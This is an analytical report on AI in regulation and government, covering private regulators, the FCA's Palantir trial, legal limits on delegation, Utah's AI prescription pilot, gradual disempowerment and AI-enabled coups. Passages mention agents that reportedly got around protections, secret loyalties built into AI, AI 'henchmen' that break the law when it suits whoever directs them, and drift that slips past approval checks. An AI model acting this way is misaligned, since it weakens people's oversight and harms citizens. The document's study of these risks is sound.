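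In 2025, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, proposed a far larger plan to use AI to help repeal half of all federal regulations by January 2026. DOGE promised that this would save 93% of the staff hours. That autumn, Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, reported that the expected large number of repeals had not happened.

### Quick clearance and better drafts

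A firm that isn't sure whether a plan is legal may have to pay for a lawyer's opinion or wait for the regulator's. *When regulations hinder entrepreneurship, we all lose out* (Nay and Paredes, 2025) proposes that regulators host an AI agent to answer such questions "in short order". Engineers would first encode the rules so that a language model could apply them, taking account of official guidance, industry practice and court opinions. A firm would then describe its plan, and the agent would approve it, ask for more information, raise concerns or refer it to someone at the regulator, with an explanation in each case. The agent could also make a first assessment of licence and permit applications.

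John Nay founded and runs Norm Ai, which sells AI for regulatory compliance. Troy Paredes, a former member of the Securities and Exchange Commission, also works there (Norm Ai, 2026). Both would benefit if regulators adopted the idea.

Nay and Paredes do not settle how far an approval would protect a firm. If the regulator could still punish a firm for a plan its agent had approved, cautious firms would keep paying lawyers. But if the approval bound the regulator, one mistake by the agent would give permission to every firm that asked the same question. The regulator could instead treat an approval as binding until it was withdrawn, but only for firms that had described their plans truthfully. Even then, AI would be approving plans that nobody at the regulator had seen, which goes beyond anything Mills recommends.

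Their other proposal is to test rules before adopting them. An agency that wanted companies to disclose a risk could have AI judge which of many sample disclosures would satisfy the draft rule, and predict how different readers would react to them. Officials could then change a definition and run the same samples again, comparing dozens of versions that would take far too long to test by hand. The results would show what a draft permits more reliably than how people would behave under it, because their behavior has to be forecast.

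Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, objects to letting AI write agencies' drafts. In a talk summarised in *A CFTC Commissioner's and Legal Scholar's Perspectives on AI and Regulatory Accountability* (Gundani, 2025), Dooling argued that officials think a problem through by writing about it, so an agency that only edits a machine's draft may never do the reasoning that American law expects of it. Dooling accepts software that removes duplicate public comments, but not software that decides which comments are important or representative, because it could miss dissent.

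This objection applies more to using AI to draft rules than to using it to test them. If officials write a rule themselves and an AI test then shows that it would ban something harmless, they have more to think about.

### Private regulators that compete

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) doubt that governments will build good enough tools. Public agencies struggle to recruit top engineers, and those they hire have little incentive to invent new methods of regulation. At the time, Hadfield was a law professor at Toronto and an adviser to OpenAI, and Clark was a founder of Anthropic, so both had ties to companies that their proposal would regulate.

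Under their plan, a government would set the outcome it wanted, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It would license several private regulators that could show their methods achieved that outcome. Each car company would have to hire one of them, but could choose which one and switch later. The private regulator would have the government's authority to impose requirements and collect fines. It might take data directly from the cars and use machine learning to spot driving that made accidents more likely. A private regulator of banks might automatically sample their transactions and audit their AI systems.

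The private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency. The government would keep measuring their results and could suspend or revoke a licence, which is meant to stop them from competing by being lenient. Hadfield and Clark expect competition to draw investment into new ways of regulating. Officials would watch perhaps 5 or 10 regulators instead of the 1,000 firms they might watch now. A regulator could also hold licences in several countries, so its customers would not have to satisfy a separate regime in each one, and every country would still keep its own goals.

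Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that a private regulator might help its customers cheat in order to keep them, and that a government might not pay for proper supervision. They point to credit rating agencies, which had no formal government oversight before the 2008 financial crisis and were largely safe from liability for their mistakes. They also cite the US aviation regulator, whose oversight was badly underfunded before the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX. They reply that rival regulators would have a reason to expose cheating, and that the fees firms paid would cover part of the cost. These safeguards help only if the government acts on what it learns.

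The government would also have to measure the outcome for itself. This is fairly easy for car accidents. For money laundering, Hadfield and Clark suggest auditing random samples of transactions, but it is seldom clear from a transaction whether the money is criminal. Measurement would be hardest for an AI model that might one day cause a catastrophe, because there would be no accident rate to check beforehand. Competition among regulators would also be difficult there, since Hadfield and Clark concede that if only two or three companies develop a type of AI, they could hardly support several regulators.

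### The officials AI would replace

Coglianese and Lai (2022) argue in *Algorithm v. Algorithm* that the choice between AI and human officials should depend on which would do a given job better. Critics point out that government AI can be biased, hard to understand and accountable to nobody, but Coglianese and Lai reply that human officials can be too. In their Regulatory Review essay *Digital Versus Human Algorithms* (2022), they note that people get tired, forget things, favour evidence that confirms what they already think and give in to groupthink, among other failings. People are also slow. In early 2022 the Internal Revenue Service estimated that it still had a backlog of up to 35 million tax returns, and it planned to hire as many as 10,000 people to work through it.

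Officials are also open to influence. Hadfield and Clark mention lobbying, campaign money, friendships across an industry and the habit of relying on companies for information. An inspector might also hope for a job at the bank they inspect. Software has no such motive, but the people who supply it, configure it or choose its data might. Using AI would therefore move this problem to a smaller group of people and might make it harder to see.

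Coglianese and Lai say that an agency adopting AI must be able to state its goal precisely, have relevant, current data, and test whether the system improves on what its staff do now. In The Regulatory Review's *Administrative Law and AI's Overconfidence*, Coglianese goes further and argues that an agency would almost certainly be acting arbitrarily if it deliberately refused to use a tool that tests had shown to be better than people. American courts can overturn an agency's decision for being arbitrary.

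General chatbots do not pass this test on policy questions. ChatGPT told Coglianese that the Environmental Protection Agency should lower its limit for ozone in the air from 70 to 60 parts per billion. The agency sets essentially one national limit per pollutant, so nobody can check how often ChatGPT gets such limits right. Officials would still have to study the health evidence, consider alternatives and estimate the effects of each. Coglianese's argument therefore supports using AI for frequent tasks with results that officials can check, such as choosing sites to inspect, much more strongly than it supports using AI to make policy.

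Someone also has to make the comparison and act on it. Ben Zipperer, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, said at a panel covered by Government Executive that a company that replaces its workers with bad AI will lose sales, but a public agency faces no such check. An agency under pressure to cut staff might adopt a tool that does worse than the people it replaces and never run the test that would show this.

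Better tools could also make regulators harder to control. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes a "capability-accountability trap" that American government has faced since 1887. New technology forces agencies to become more expert, and the more expert they are, the less courts and Congress understand what they do. Judges have responded by checking whether agencies followed the right procedure, largely without reviewing the substance of their decisions. Caputo thinks AI might offer a way out. It could if judges and legislators had capable AI of their own, but if only the agencies have it, the gap in understanding will widen.

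### Dependence on a few suppliers

Few regulators can build a leading AI model, so most will rent one. *The Automated State* (Engstrom, 2024) lists the difficulty of overseeing purchased systems among the old worries about government technology that AI is making worse.

The FCA faced this objection in March 2026, when it hired the American data company Palantir for a 12-week trial worth £375,000. FStech's *Palantir wins FCA contract to analyse sensitive UK data*, citing The Guardian, reported that Palantir would analyse data including case files, reports of suspected wrongdoing and consumer complaints, to see whether its software could help the FCA detect fraud, money laundering and insider trading. According to Reuters (2026), Members of Parliament worried about Palantir's access to the data and the risk of a monopoly, and an FCA official assured them that the company would not see regulatory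 intelligence.

The FCA defended the trial by saying it had kept control. The Stack quotes the FCA's director of data as saying that the trial was not "an operational AI system", that the FCA held the encryption keys and that all the data stayed in Britain. FStech's *FCA defends Palantir deal as MPs raise data concerns* reports that Palantir had to delete the data afterwards and that the FCA saw no risk of long-term lock-in. Rathi acknowledged "a big strategic question" about the role of large technology companies in public work, but argued that fighting financial crime requires the best tools.

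These safeguards protect the data better than they protect the FCA's independence. Encryption keys can stop a supplier from reading files, but they do not help a regulator whose staff can no longer find anything without the supplier's software. One short trial is unlikely to create that dependence, but years of renewals might. Colbert (2026) reported in *Revealed* that the British government's deals with Palantir had reached £992 million by October 2026.

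Leaving a supplier can take years. In November 2026 a health minister announced that the National Health Service's contract with Palantir would end, and said this would fix an "over-dependence" on one supplier. The contract runs until March 2029, more than two years after the announcement, according to *WIN* (2026), an article by Good Law Project, which had campaigned against the contract.

A regulator may also have to supervise the companies it depends on. Rathi wants firms to map their reliance on AI developers, and pointed to Britain's regime for "critical third parties", which lets financial regulators oversee suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. If the FCA's agents ran on a model from one of those suppliers, the FCA would have a reason to go easy on that company. At the panel that Government Executive covered, J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen warned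 that officials who use Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, might get answers that reflect Musk's opinions.

Regulators can reduce the risk by building some tools themselves, as the FCA is doing for authorisations, and by designing the rest so that they can switch models. They could also keep their checks independent by choosing a different model from the one most of their firms use. Mills warns that shared models could create common points of failure across finance.

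### Firms that learn what the regulator's AI wants

If a regulator's AI reads a firm's documents first, the firm will want to know what the AI rates well. The firm's own AI could write a hundred versions of a report and submit the one most likely to pass. A clearance agent of the kind Nay and Paredes propose could make this easier, because a firm could keep rewording a doubtful plan until the agent approved it. If the regulator's system ran on a widely available model, the firm could privately test drafts on that model before submitting one.

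Secrecy would help enforcement, but citizens and firms also need to know how the state chooses whom to investigate. Karanicolas advises agencies to withhold details only where publishing them would clearly harm enforcement and that harm outweighs the public's interest in knowing. For example, a regulator could publish what its system looks for and how often it is wrong, but keep the exact thresholds secret.

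Firms and criminals also game existing rules. A launderer may deposit $9,000 at a time to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold. The Treasury would have to amend a regulation to move that threshold, whereas a regulator could change its AI's tests every week. The regulator could also record each time a firm consults a clearance agent and limit how often it may do so. An investigator who saw that a firm had asked forty versions of the same question would learn a good deal about what it was trying to do.

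The best protection against gaming is evidence that the firm did not write. A bank can polish its own reports, but it has much less control over its customers' complaints or the records of the banks it trades with. Mills's proposal to track complaints and prices across the market would be harder to game than a tool that reads each firm's submissions. Unannounced visits by human inspectors would be harder still, provided the regulator still employs enough of them who can examine a firm without the AI's help.

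## The case for delegating only within legal limits

Under the Mills Review's plan, AI could prepare a supervisory action, but a person would have to sign it. Many lawyers want a limit of this kind, though they disagree about where to set it. AI would save little time if a person had to approve every step, but if the only test were whether AI did a task well, even the most important tasks could be handed over.

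*(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) looks to administrative law, which controls what government agencies may do, for a middle course. Caputo, the Oxford researcher who later described the capability-accountability trap, points out that legislatures already face a similar problem. Congress cannot work out a safe level of ozone, so it gave that job to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which now knows far more about ozone than Congress does. An agency may also drift from its purpose, perhaps because it has grown close to the industry it regulates. Similarly, AI systems may know more than the people who use them, and they may be misaligned, meaning they pursue something other than what those people want.

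Congress and the courts cannot redo an agency's work without losing the benefit of having an agency, so they have limited what agencies may decide and set rules for how they must decide it. Caputo writes mainly about using AI to govern AI, but a bank or financial regulator could apply the same limits.

### Rules for agencies, applied to AI

In a 1928 tariff case, the Supreme Court held that when Congress gives an agency power, it must also give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. A bank that told an AI agent to "manage money-laundering risk" would not meet that standard. A better instruction would be to close an alert only if the customer's records explain where the money came from. Courts enforce the principle loosely, and the Supreme Court has not struck down a federal law for violating it since the 1930s. Banks would need to be stricter with AI, because an agent could misapply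 a vague instruction to thousands of customers before anyone noticed.

An AI agent may also be unsure whether its instructions cover a case. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Caputo says this was because deference gave agencies too much autonomy with too little oversight. By the same reasoning, an AI agent should refer doubts about its authority to a person.

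Some decisions are so important that Congress has to delegate them expressly. In 2022 the Supreme Court applied this "major questions" rule to the Clean Power Plan, holding that Congress had never clearly allowed the EPA to set emission limits by assuming that power companies would switch away from coal. Caputo suggests a similar rule for the military use of autonomous AI and for critical risk thresholds, because lives depend on them. People would either make these decisions or closely direct any AI that did. In a bank, the equivalent might be letting an AI agent close alerts that no analyst ever sees. The board should decide that openly, because otherwise a software update could introduce it as a default setting.

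Courts also check an agency's reasons. The agency must give its real reasons when it acts, and its lawyers cannot substitute better ones later. In 1983 the Supreme Court rejected a decision by the federal road safety agency to drop a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in cars. The agency dropped the rule because it expected carmakers to fit belts that people could unhook, but it had never considered requiring airbags alone. The judges could notice this omission without being engineers. Lawyers call this "hard look" review. An AI agent could likewise be required to write down its reasons as it decides, so that a reviewer can look for options it missed.

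The reviewer also needs the full record, because courts expect an agency to consider all the evidence before it, including evidence against its decision. Suppose an agent investigating the shopkeeper finds a news story about a police raid on the shop and leaves it out of its summary. The summary would look sound, but a log of every document the agent opened would reveal the omission. Software can keep such a log with almost no extra work, whereas a human analyst would spend half the day writing it.

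Agencies must also publish most proposed rules and respond to public comments on them. In 1977 a federal appeals court refused to enforce a food safety rule on smoked fish against a whitefish processor because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not disclosed the science behind the rule or answered the objection that the required heat would make whitefish unsaleable. Caputo values public comment partly because it makes decisions more legitimate and partly because the people affected know things that officials don't. A shopkeepers' association might explain that its members deposit cash in amounts just under $10,000 because their insurance covers no more than that on the premises. Nobody could consult the public on each alert, so a bank or regulator would need to do so when choosing the filters.

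### Two decisions inside an AI company

Caputo's first example is setting the threshold at which a developer must run a full safety evaluation of a model. The threshold depends on what models can do, what is happening in the world, and how risks differ between fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Caputo thinks a company could reasonably let AI do the research and propose a threshold, if the AI had clear guidance and a required process to follow. An accountable person might still have to accept or reject the result.

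Suppose the company's guidance requires a full evaluation before release for any model that could help a novice make a pathogen. The AI proposes a cheap screening quiz, with a full evaluation only for models that score above 60%. The person in charge can ask which other scores the AI considered, and whether any model already known to be dangerous would have scored below 60%. Someone without a biology degree could answer both questions. But if the same AI supplies all the answers, the person has little basis for rejecting the threshold. Caputo also lists critical risk thresholds among the decisions that people might have to keep, so it is very important that the person can assess the threshold before approving it.

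The second example is red-teaming, where a company must decide how to assign a limited number of testers to attack its models. Caputo considers assigning them a good job for AI, which can combine more data than a manager can and may be less biased by old assumptions about where the danger lies. The AI would have to explain its choices, and a person would have to approve any major shift.

That safeguard would miss gradual changes. If 40% of the testers work on cybersecurity and the AI cuts that share by one percentage point a week, no single change is large enough to need approval, but after 40 weeks nobody is testing for cyberattacks. The company could catch this by limiting the total change allowed since the last approval. It could also let a few testers pick their own targets and compare their findings with those from the targets the AI picks. That comparison would give the company regular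 evidence of whether the AI is choosing well, which makes red-teaming easier to delegate than threshold-setting.

### Where AI differs from an official

Nobody can fire an AI agent, sue it or question it under oath, as they could an official who abuses power. The penalties therefore have to fall on the people who chose and configured the agent, which is fair only if they could have prevented its mistake.

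Courts can also find out when an agency's stated reasons are false. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the Commerce Department's claim that it was adding a citizenship question to the census to help enforce voting rights, because internal documents and testimony showed that this reason was contrived. An AI system's explanation may also differ from what produced its decision, but there may be no colleagues to question or emails to read. Caputo hopes researchers can find the real reasons by examining a model's internal workings and reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers. If these methods prove reliable, which is disputed, people could understand AI decisions better than those of human agencies.

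AI has one advantage over an official when a decision is investigated. An investigator can resubmit the shopkeeper's file with a different name or neighbourhood, see whether the answer changes, and repeat the test a thousand times. An official who knew about the investigation would be on guard by the time the second file arrived.

The more serious weakness in the comparison is the lack of a judge. Administrative law has force because an outside court can overturn an agency's decisions. In both of Caputo's company examples, the person who reviews the AI works for the company and may want the new model released on time. Reasons and records help only if they reach someone who can reject the decision and has nothing to gain from approving it. A bank's examiner could fill that role, but most AI developers have no equivalent. Caputo calls the analysis preliminary and accepts that administrative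 law often fits AI badly.

### Why agencies have power in the first place

Another objection would apply even if an AI system gave its real reasons and kept a perfect log. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the American law professor Danielle Citron argued that automated systems were eroding the right to notice and a fair hearing. Programmers who turned a benefits law into code could change its meaning without any public process, and people who lost their benefits might never find out why. In Colorado's benefits system, for example, programmers had encoded hundreds of rules wrongly.

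Ryan Calo and Citron took this further in *The Automated Administrative State* (2021). Legislatures give agencies power because agency staff have expertise and can use judgement where a statute would be too rigid. If an agency hands that judgement to a machine its staff cannot explain, it undermines its claim to that power. Karanicolas, citing them, lists agencies' expertise and their "essential human character" among the things AI puts at risk. Congress would question the need for an agency that only passed files to a rented model, since Congress could rent the model itself.

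Coglianese and Lai's case for using whichever works better, a person or a machine, suggests a reply to Calo and Citron. Experts have always used instruments, and the EPA does not lose authority by measuring ozone with a machine. But its chemists can test the machine on a sample whose ozone content they already know. An examiner can likewise test an agent that spots late filings by giving it files with known dates. Calo and Citron's argument is much stronger for deciding whether a bank deserves a penalty, because there are no cases with known answers to test the agent on.

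The argument is also stronger against automating oversight than against automating compliance, because no legislature gave a bank power over the public for its wisdom about customers. A bank that lets AI draft its reports may produce bad reports, but it does not weaken the case for having banks.

### What the law already says

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to have software, including AI, decide something about them entirely on its own if the decision affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still give their side, contest the outcome and ask for a human to intervene.

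A company cannot always avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve what the software recommends. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score can count as the decision if a lender relies on it heavily. In anti-money-laundering work, Article 22 would seldom cover closing an alert, because the customer's situation stays the same, but it could cover automatically blocking the account. American federal law has no general equivalent. Britain loosened its version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which allows more automated decisions as long as people can challenge them and get human review.

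Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, so anyone relying on Article 14 needs to check which timetable is in force. Article 14 may not matter much to the bank in the shopkeeper's case, because the Act's high-risk category for credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud.

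Neither article says who is to blame when an agent breaks the law. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), addressed this on 8 October 2026, after asking OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about tests and deployments in which agents reportedly got around protections and, in some cases, reached outside systems. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). The ICO was making enquiries and had not found anyone in breach (Neely, 2026, *AI agents*).

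Earlier in the year, the ICO said that organisations are responsible for the agents they develop, deploy or integrate into their systems. That makes a firm answerable for an agent's mistakes, but it doesn't settle which tasks the firm should delegate. The ICO is writing a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, and in mid-November its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed guidance on the subject as forthcoming. Until these are published, a British firm that gives an agent a new task has to judge for itself how much supervision will look adequate afterwards.

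### Five questions to ask about a task

Caputo leaves exact decision rules to future work. One starting point is the 1976 Supreme Court case *Mathews v. Eldridge*. George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits without first getting a hearing. The court weighed what he stood to lose, how likely a mistake was, how much a hearing would reduce that risk, and what a hearing would cost the government. The court ruled against him, partly because he could have a full hearing later and recover the missed payments.

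That case and the rules above suggest five questions:

1. How much could a person lose if the decision is wrong?
2. Can the institution reverse it?
3. Can someone check the output against evidence that did not come from the AI?
4. Does the decision involve a choice between values, such as privacy and catching criminals?
5. Who answers for the result?

Here is how the shopkeeper's case looks under each.

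| Step | Possible loss | Reversible? | Checkable? | Value choice? | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the filters | Missed crime, or needless suspicion of many customers | Yes, for later deposits | Yes, on old transactions | Yes | Bank managers |
| Raising an alert | An analyst's time | Yes | Yes | No | Bank managers |
| Closing an alert | A crime goes unreported | Only if someone reopens it | Partly, by sampling | Sometimes | The bank |
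| Filing a report | Secret suspicion of a customer | Rarely | Partly | Sometimes | The bank |
| Inspecting the bank | Unfair criticism, or a bad bank passes | Mostly | Yes, from its files | Sometimes | The regulator |
| Imposing a penalty | Money and reputation | Yes, on appeal | Yes, in court | Yes | The regulator |
| Deciding the appeal | A final loss | Rarely | Partly, from published reasons | Yes | The judges |

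Software can safely raise alerts on its own. It should recommend filters but not choose them, because a person has to decide how many innocent customers the bank may trouble for each launderer it catches. AI can test the filters on past transactions and show managers the downsides of each.

The hardest decision is whether to let an agent close alerts. One mistake seldom matters much, but an agent that closes 50,000 alerts a year on the same faulty reasoning has in effect changed the bank's policy. The questions should therefore cover these decisions as a group as well as individually. An agent might close routine alerts if analysts later recheck a random sample, while a person reviews riskier alerts before they are closed. The agent should also record why it closed each alert, even though FinCEN encourages this rather than requiring it.

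A person should decide whether to file a report, because it is secret and the customer cannot object to it. AI can still gather the evidence and draft the report.

In an inspection, AI can search the bank's files and flag possible problems, ideally with a different model from the one the bank uses, but the examiner should decide what to criticise. For penalties and appeals, AI should only do research. An official may have to defend a penalty in court, like the one against bunq, and so needs to understand the reasons for it before imposing it.

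Governments already sort tasks along these lines. Since 2019, Canada has required federal agencies to assess the risk of automated decisions, with heavier duties for riskier ones. Karanicolas warns that such assessments depend on the spirit in which agencies apply them, and that they deal better with predictable, measurable harms than with harm to one individual. An agency that wants to automate a task can usually find a way to rate it as low-risk, so someone outside the agency should at least be able to see the agency's answers and dispute them. Karanicolas also thinks that putting a person in the process is not enough, because human review is not always meaningful.

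### Acne prescriptions in Utah

The level of delegation for a task can change over time. Utah is testing a way to give AI more authority as evidence comes in. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree with a company to adjust how a rule applies to one product for a limited, supervised period. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office cannot do this without the agency that regulates the industry.

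In October 2026, Nolla Health began letting AI issue first prescriptions for acne under such an agreement. Adults in Utah fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone. The AI can choose only from preapproved topical treatments, and it does not handle severe acne.

Doctors' involvement in Utah's pilot of AI-issued prescriptions shrinks in three stages. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves every prescription before it goes out. The AI then issues prescriptions itself, and a doctor reviews each one afterwards, until the pilot reaches 500 patients. After that, doctors review only a sample. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), which draws on the company's blog, describes reviews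 at least weekly in the second stage. In the third, it describes a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation.

To move up a stage, the company needs 95% agreement between the AI and doctors, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. The first two conditions are easier to meet than they sound. Nolla had already reported that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations, so the AI could do slightly worse and still pass. And 500 patients without a serious adverse event would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 6 in 1,000, which may be tolerable for acne cream but would be alarming for a drug that can kill.

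The contract is stricter about who is liable for mistakes. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes Nolla fully responsible for monitoring and running the system, and bars Nolla from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm. The agreement lasts 12 months. Unless the state extends it, the AI loses its authority to prescribe, so officials can take the task back without proving that something went wrong.

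Staged delegation has critics. In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter urging the state to suspend an earlier pilot, in which AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) replied that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal in the first phase, which did not address the worry about later phases. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) objected that under such designs human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

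Occasional review is reasonable if early results are good and the checkers are independent. Nolla's chief medical adviser is on the team of doctors overseeing its pilot, so the state has reason to have outsiders recheck some cases. Utah also cannot waive federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises the question of whether the app is a medical device that needs the FDA's permission.

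A bank could introduce an alert-closing agent in the same way, with analysts approving the first few hundred closures, then reviewing every closure after the fact, then checking samples. But nobody complains that a bank wrongly closed an alert about them, whereas acne patients can see when a treatment fails and message a doctor through the app. If analysts rechecked only a tenth of closures, the bank would probably never find out about most of the mistakes in the rest. It would need larger samples than Utah's, and could also mix old cases of proven laundering into the agent's workload to see how many it closed.

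## The case that replacing officials with AI weakens human control

Legal limits on delegation usually apply to one task at a time. An agency could hand over each task to AI for a good reason, keep a human signature on every penalty, and still end up with almost no staff. Some researchers think this would weaken people's control over the agency even if AI did every task well, because the staff helped keep it serving the public.

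*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives the best-known version of this argument. The term means that people lose influence over the economy, culture and government as these stop needing human work. This could happen without anyone planning it, even if every AI system follows its instructions.

### Why states serve the people they need

The argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states mostly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
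2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on human labour and thought.
3. If AI does the work instead, people lose the influence that came from being needed, and their deliberate acts also count for less.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful behaviour, AI will pursue the reward more effectively than people do.
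5. The damage spreads, because companies can use money to change policy, and policy can make them richer.
6. If all these systems drift together, people could permanently lose the power to command resources or affect what happens, and might not even be able to keep themselves alive.

Governments need taxes, so they have a reason to educate people and keep them productive. Even dictators need soldiers and police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive to their people because rulers depended on them. In South Korea and Taiwan, authoritarian governments invested in education and the rule of law, and both countries became democracies within about two generations.

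The closest thing to a test is the rentier state, a country whose government lives mainly on oil or other outside income. Such a government needs little tax from its citizens, so they have less leverage over it, and it can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. Kulveit and colleagues expect a government that lived on taxes from AI companies to behave in a similar way. Citizens would then have only voting and the law to keep it responsive.

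Citizens might keep control of a state that didn't need their work. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it still is one. But Norway also needs its people to teach, nurse and pay income tax, so it doesn't show what would happen in a country that needed nobody's work. No such country has ever existed, so nobody can say how much influence people get from being needed. Kulveit and colleagues think this is also why people overlook how much they get.

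*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether institutions now serve people as well as Kulveit and colleagues assume. If they don't, the feedback that should correct them may be broken before AI replaces anyone. That would make the situation more worrying, but it would also mean that having people in an institution protects the public less than the argument suggests.

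### A regulator without examiners

Suppose a banking regulator with 400 examiners starts using AI agents to read banks' files and draft findings. The drafts are good and the work goes faster, so the regulator stops hiring trainees. But an examiner who spends a week inside a bank learns things that no file contains, such as which manager the staff are afraid of. The regulator loses this knowledge as examiners retire, and those who remain may also lose some of their skill at checking the AI.

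By the third year, agents inspect small banks on their own and 150 examiners are left. Tests show the agents miss fewer violations than people did, but the regulator now has fewer potential witnesses to its own misconduct. Suppose the director quietly drops a case against a friend's bank. If 40 employees know about the case, and each independently has a 2% chance of telling a journalist or a legislator, there is a 55% chance that at least one will. If only three know, the chance is 6%.

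By the fifth year, AI agents prepare the penalties, the director signs them, and 20 employees remain. Suppose the director wants to punish a bank for lending to an opposition newspaper. The director only has to instruct an agent. Before, examiners would have had to write up violations and a lawyer would have had to approve the case, and any of them could have refused, stalled or resigned in public.

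Eventually the regulator consists of a director, a few engineers and a contract with an AI supplier. When a new government proposes to cut its powers, hardly anyone objects, because few people would protest to defend a software contract. The examiners could have drawn support from their union, former colleagues across the industry and neighbours who knew what they did all day.

Each step saved money and improved results on whatever the regulator measured. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, in which services get better and crime may fall while citizens have less and less say. In absolute disempowerment, people also lose basic freedoms. They add that leaders might welcome the change because AI staff, if successfully controlled, do not build their own power bases, take bribes or object on grounds of conscience.

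Some officials leak to protect their friends, and some delay policies that an elected government is entitled to adopt. Replacing them with AI could give voters more control over an agency, provided the people instructing the AI answer to voters. The legislature could also replace some of the lost checks with formal ones, such as requiring the regulator to report every dropped case to a committee. That would be more reliable than hoping for a leak, but a friendly majority could repeal the requirement, while officials can leak without anyone's permission.

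### Officials who say no

In the regulator's decline, nobody tried to escape control until the director saw the chance. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how AI could help people who already want power to take it. A coup has always needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials. Leaders could avoid needing their cooperation by replacing them with AI systems loyal only to the leaders. Someone could also build a secret loyalty into systems that appear to serve everyone, or a small group could keep the most capable AI for itself.

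Refusals have mattered in ordinary agencies too. In September 1972, President Nixon's lawyer John Dean gave the head of the Internal Revenue Service, Johnnie Walters, a list of hundreds of the president's opponents to investigate. Walters locked the list in a safe, with the Treasury secretary's backing, and later gave it to a congressional committee. But refusal doesn't always work. A year later, Nixon's attorney general and his deputy left office rather than fire the prosecutor investigating the president. The next official in line fired the prosecutor, though the public still learned what had happened because the other two had left.

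In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) worry about "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to whoever directs them and obey the law only when breaking it would cause that person trouble. A human official may hesitate to break the law for fear of prison, a lawsuit or disgrace, but these reasons don't apply to an AI agent.

One example is a prison warden who wants to punish an inmate for insulting a guard. The warden sends the pharmacy a forged doctor's note to stop the inmate's medicine, which permanently damages the inmate's eyesight. In the United States, the inmate could sue the warden under a federal civil rights law, and the state would probably pay the damages. If an AI system runs the prison and does the same thing, the inmate may get nothing, because the law covers only a "person", the state may be immune from suit, and the medical staff were deceived. A legislature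 could close this gap by letting inmates sue the state, but that would compensate the inmate only after the injury.

No one has carried out a coup with an AI workforce, so this argument rests on the history of human refusals and on an assumption about how AI staff would behave. AI companies train their models to refuse some requests, but whether AI agents in government would refuse illegal orders depends on how their developers build them and who can change them afterwards.

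### Building the refusal into the agent

O'Keefe and colleagues propose that governments use only AI agents designed to obey the law. Such an agent would refuse illegal orders and would not use illegal means to carry out legal ones. Older proposals assumed that programmers must translate each law into code. Current models can read statutes and court decisions directly, so an agent could look up the relevant law and consult a lawyer when the answer was unclear. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) want governments to verify that agents will obey the law, even when told not to, before giving them official power.

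To enforce this, the law would bar other agents from sensitive government jobs, much as it bars some people with criminal records. Courts could cancel regulatory orders issued by a lawless agent. The government's agents could refuse to deal with any agent that lacked proof of good behaviour, and Congress could require agencies to run their agents on chips that accept only certified software. Agents would have legal duties without the full rights of a person. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) finds a precedent for such a status in Spanish law, which recognises entities without legal personality.

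O'Keefe and colleagues are sceptical of simply banning government AI. A ban would deprive citizens of better services, and officials may need trusted AI to monitor the AI that companies use. Foreign governments might also adopt AI anyway and put pressure on the United States to follow.

A well-designed agent could be more dependable than a human official, because it has no career to protect and would keep refusing illegal orders however often they were repeated. But copies of one agent will tend to react alike, whereas 400 examiners can each decide for themselves. If someone retrains the agent to accept illegal orders, every copy may comply. A government that relied on agents to refuse such orders would therefore need to keep its leaders from altering the agents, perhaps by giving a court or the legislature control over updates.

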